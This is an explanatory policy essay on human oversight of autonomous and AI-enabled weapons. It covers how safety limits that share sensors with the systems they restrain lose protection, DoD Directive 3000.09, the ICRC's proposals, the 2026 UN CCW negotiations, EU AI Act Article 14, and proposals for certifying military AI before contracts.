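A limit may rely on the same information as the system it restrains. Suppose Iran had protected flights from Tehran's airport by forbidding the Tor-M1 launcher to fire at anything between bearings of 120 and 170 degrees. Flight 752 was inside that sector, but the launcher's misalignment of 107 degrees made it appear at 250 degrees, where firing would have been allowed. The rule would instead have protected the sky between true bearings of 13 and 63 degrees, northeast of the launcher and well away from the airport.

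The loss of protection can be large even if shared faults are fairly uncommon. Suppose a system wrongly decides to fire on one friendly aircraft in 10,000, and a separate limit blocks 99 of every 100 such shots. If the two fail independently, one friendly aircraft in a million is still shot at. Now suppose that a fifth of the system's errors come from a bad sensor that the limit also uses, and that the limit blocks none of those. The share of errors that get through is then

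0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208

and the system fires on about one friendly aircraft in 48,000. The limit has made the system about five times as safe instead of a hundred times.

A limit is therefore more useful if it depends on something separate, such as a clock, a second compass, a receiver for civilian transponder signals or a lock that only a distant headquarters can release. The designer has to trace where each input comes from, because two displays that look independent may both rely on one radar.

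### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out American policy on these weapons. It covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which can engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Developers must design both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

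Just Security notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and where it operates.

Other parts of the directive are more specific about what must be known. Testing has to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions, including against an adaptive enemy. A weapon has to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request operator input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily and see the system's status, but the directive doesn't require anyone to be able to list the weapon's trigger conditions.

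This standard is sensible in principle, but the Pentagon does not quantify "sufficient". "As anticipated" also depends on someone having anticipated the right thing. Patriot crews expected their system to tell aircraft from missiles, and it sometimes failed to. A weapon can meet its users' expectations in every test they think to run and still fail in conditions they did not test.

The directive calls for new tests after a change to a weapon, including a search for new operating states. That suits hand-written software, because engineers can list its states and the transitions between them. But a retrained network may keep the same operating states and still classify some targets differently as friend or enemy.

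A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or heavy attacks, which is roughly the job of Patriot and Aegis. Breaking Defense, a military news site, reported that as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through this review, and that officials can waive it for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit the waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also criticized the directive for not covering the CIA, which has used armed drones.

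A congressional watchdog reported in October that officials said the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow its own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### A revision that was due in September 2026

In June 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, or by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to its policy. The order, which Nguyen and Horowitz discuss in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, leaves accountability for military AI with the chain of command instead of outside regulators.

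Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved provisions on June 10 that emphasize human judgment and responsibility. The committee also endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The provisions would write human responsibility into law, but they don't obviously require anyone to know more about what a weapon will do.

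### What the Red Cross wants users to know

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, explained in its 2021 position that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The weapon's sensors and software determine these later, when something matches its target profile.

That description also fits an air-defense battery in automatic mode, and the ICRC proposes to ban only some of the weapons it covers. It would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons whose design or use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. For the rest, it would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, as well as use where civilians are present. In effect, the user wouldn't have to know the exact target if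 the limits made every possible target acceptable.

JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the ICRC and the United Nations renewed this call in August. They described an unpredictable weapon as one whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force, "either by design or during use". The words "during use" would seem to cover a weapon with a learned system that performs predictably on the terrain where its developers trained it, but unpredictably where a commander later sends it.

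### The UN talks in 2026

Governments have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. The *Rolling Text* (2025), drafted by the CCW's expert group, would let states use autonomous weapons only in accordance with the laws of war, and states would not acquire any that could not comply. It also refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

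Drafters then argued over what sort of duty this was. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that in early 2026 the group's chair moved human judgment and control from the part of the draft about existing law to the part about duties specific to autonomous weapons. But according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey later said it read the references to human control as neither creating new legal standards nor requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

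The draft also included a paragraph on ensuring that people adequately understand a system's effects in its context of use. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed this paragraph and added that such understanding depends on the system being predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A duty to understand effects in context is less demanding than a duty to understand the whole system, because a commander can partly satisfy it by choosing a simple context.

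The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, according to a United Nations transcript. In an earlier working paper, the ICRC (2026) found that the draft captured much of what states agreed on but lacked several critical elements that a binding treaty would need. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) called the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations a valuable framework.

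In November, the CCW's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a treaty supporter, describes the meeting's final night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

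JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterward whether it is binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, while campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Swiss officials, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the compromise a significant step forward. So far, however, the talks have given commanders no new legal duty to understand or predict what their weapons will do.

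### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to weapons, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Overseers must also be able to detect unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly, guard against automation bias, override the system and stop it.

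A company could meet this duty without being able to list a system's trigger conditions. It would have to explain what the system does well and badly, and Article 13 also requires the system's instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks. That requirement would have covered a problem like Patriot's tendency to mistake aircraft for missiles, which testers knew about, but it could not cover a failure that nobody has found or could reasonably foresee.

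The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Driverless cars mostly come under separate EU law on vehicle approval. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the duties in Article 14 until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Certification before a contract

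The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes two proposals to Congress in *Hands on the Trigger* (April 2026). The first would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive this requirement, and it would not apply to defensive systems that have to react very quickly.

A five-second delay would give someone a chance to intervene before a weapon fires, but it leaves little time to judge whether a label is right. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had ten seconds or a minute, depending on the account, and still fired. The exclusion would probably cover Patriot anyway. Without the exclusion, the delay would take a third of the 15 seconds in the airfield example.

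ARI's second proposal is more promising. Before the Pentagon awards a contract, an AI system would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. A standard document called a model card would report the assessments performed, representative training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. ARI argues that opacity and brittleness are design problems, and that once the military has fielded a system, it is largely too late to make it easier to oversee. Its example is a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would not perform well on images of Russia or Germany. A buyer who saw on the card that the training images came from Houston would know to ask for more tests.

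A card of this kind could have helped Patriot crews, who were never told about the system's known misclassification problem. To help in such cases, the card has to go to trainers and operators as well as contract officials, and developers have to revise it after every update. It would not help with failures that nobody has discovered.

Timing is also a difficulty, because the Pentagon often pays a company to develop a weapon that does not exist when the contract is signed, so there may be nothing to certify. It might work better to require certification before purchase for existing products and before fielding for new ones. If Congress wrote the explainability standard to require a full account of when a system will act, hardly any large network could pass, but a vague standard would let a company submit a plausible explanation that predicts very little. A requirement to predict the system's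 decisions in new cases, with a published error rate, would be harder to meet with a merely plausible explanation.

### Flexibility or prohibition?

ARI also gives the military's reasons for wanting autonomy. Software can search far more sensor data than people can, and a faster decision may win a fight. Above all, enemies will jam or destroy communications, and a weapon that needs human permission to act may then be useless. Limits on autonomy could also leave a base undefended in a heavy missile attack. Supporters of flexibility can add that human judgment failed on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg.

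The Pentagon is acting on this view. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans for a new command for unmanned weapons to begin initial operations by October 1, 2027, before the UN experts are due to finish their work.

ARI responds that autonomy is most useful under the same conditions that make its mistakes most dangerous. A weapon that can no longer receive orders can't be told to stop. Arguing for a new treaty, the ICRC (2026) adds that the risks will be far harder to contain once militaries have deployed these weapons widely. The legal argument for a prohibition is that commanders must distinguish civilians from military targets and weigh the likely harm, which they can't do without some idea of what the weapon will hit.

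The two sides' positions on some weapons are closer than their slogans. Suppose a navy releases a drone over empty sea for two hours and permits it to attack only large warships. The commander doesn't know which ship it will attack, but can check beforehand for ferries and neutral vessels. If the same drone searched a busy port for a week, nobody could make that check. A ban based only on the drone's design would treat the two missions alike, which is a good reason for the ICRC to consider how people use a weapon as well as its design.

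Such a ban would still be hard to apply. A government can't inspect another country's classified software, and neither the ICRC nor the UN experts have specified how accurately a commander must be able to predict a weapon's effects. Without a figure or an agreed test, a state could call almost any weapon predictable enough.
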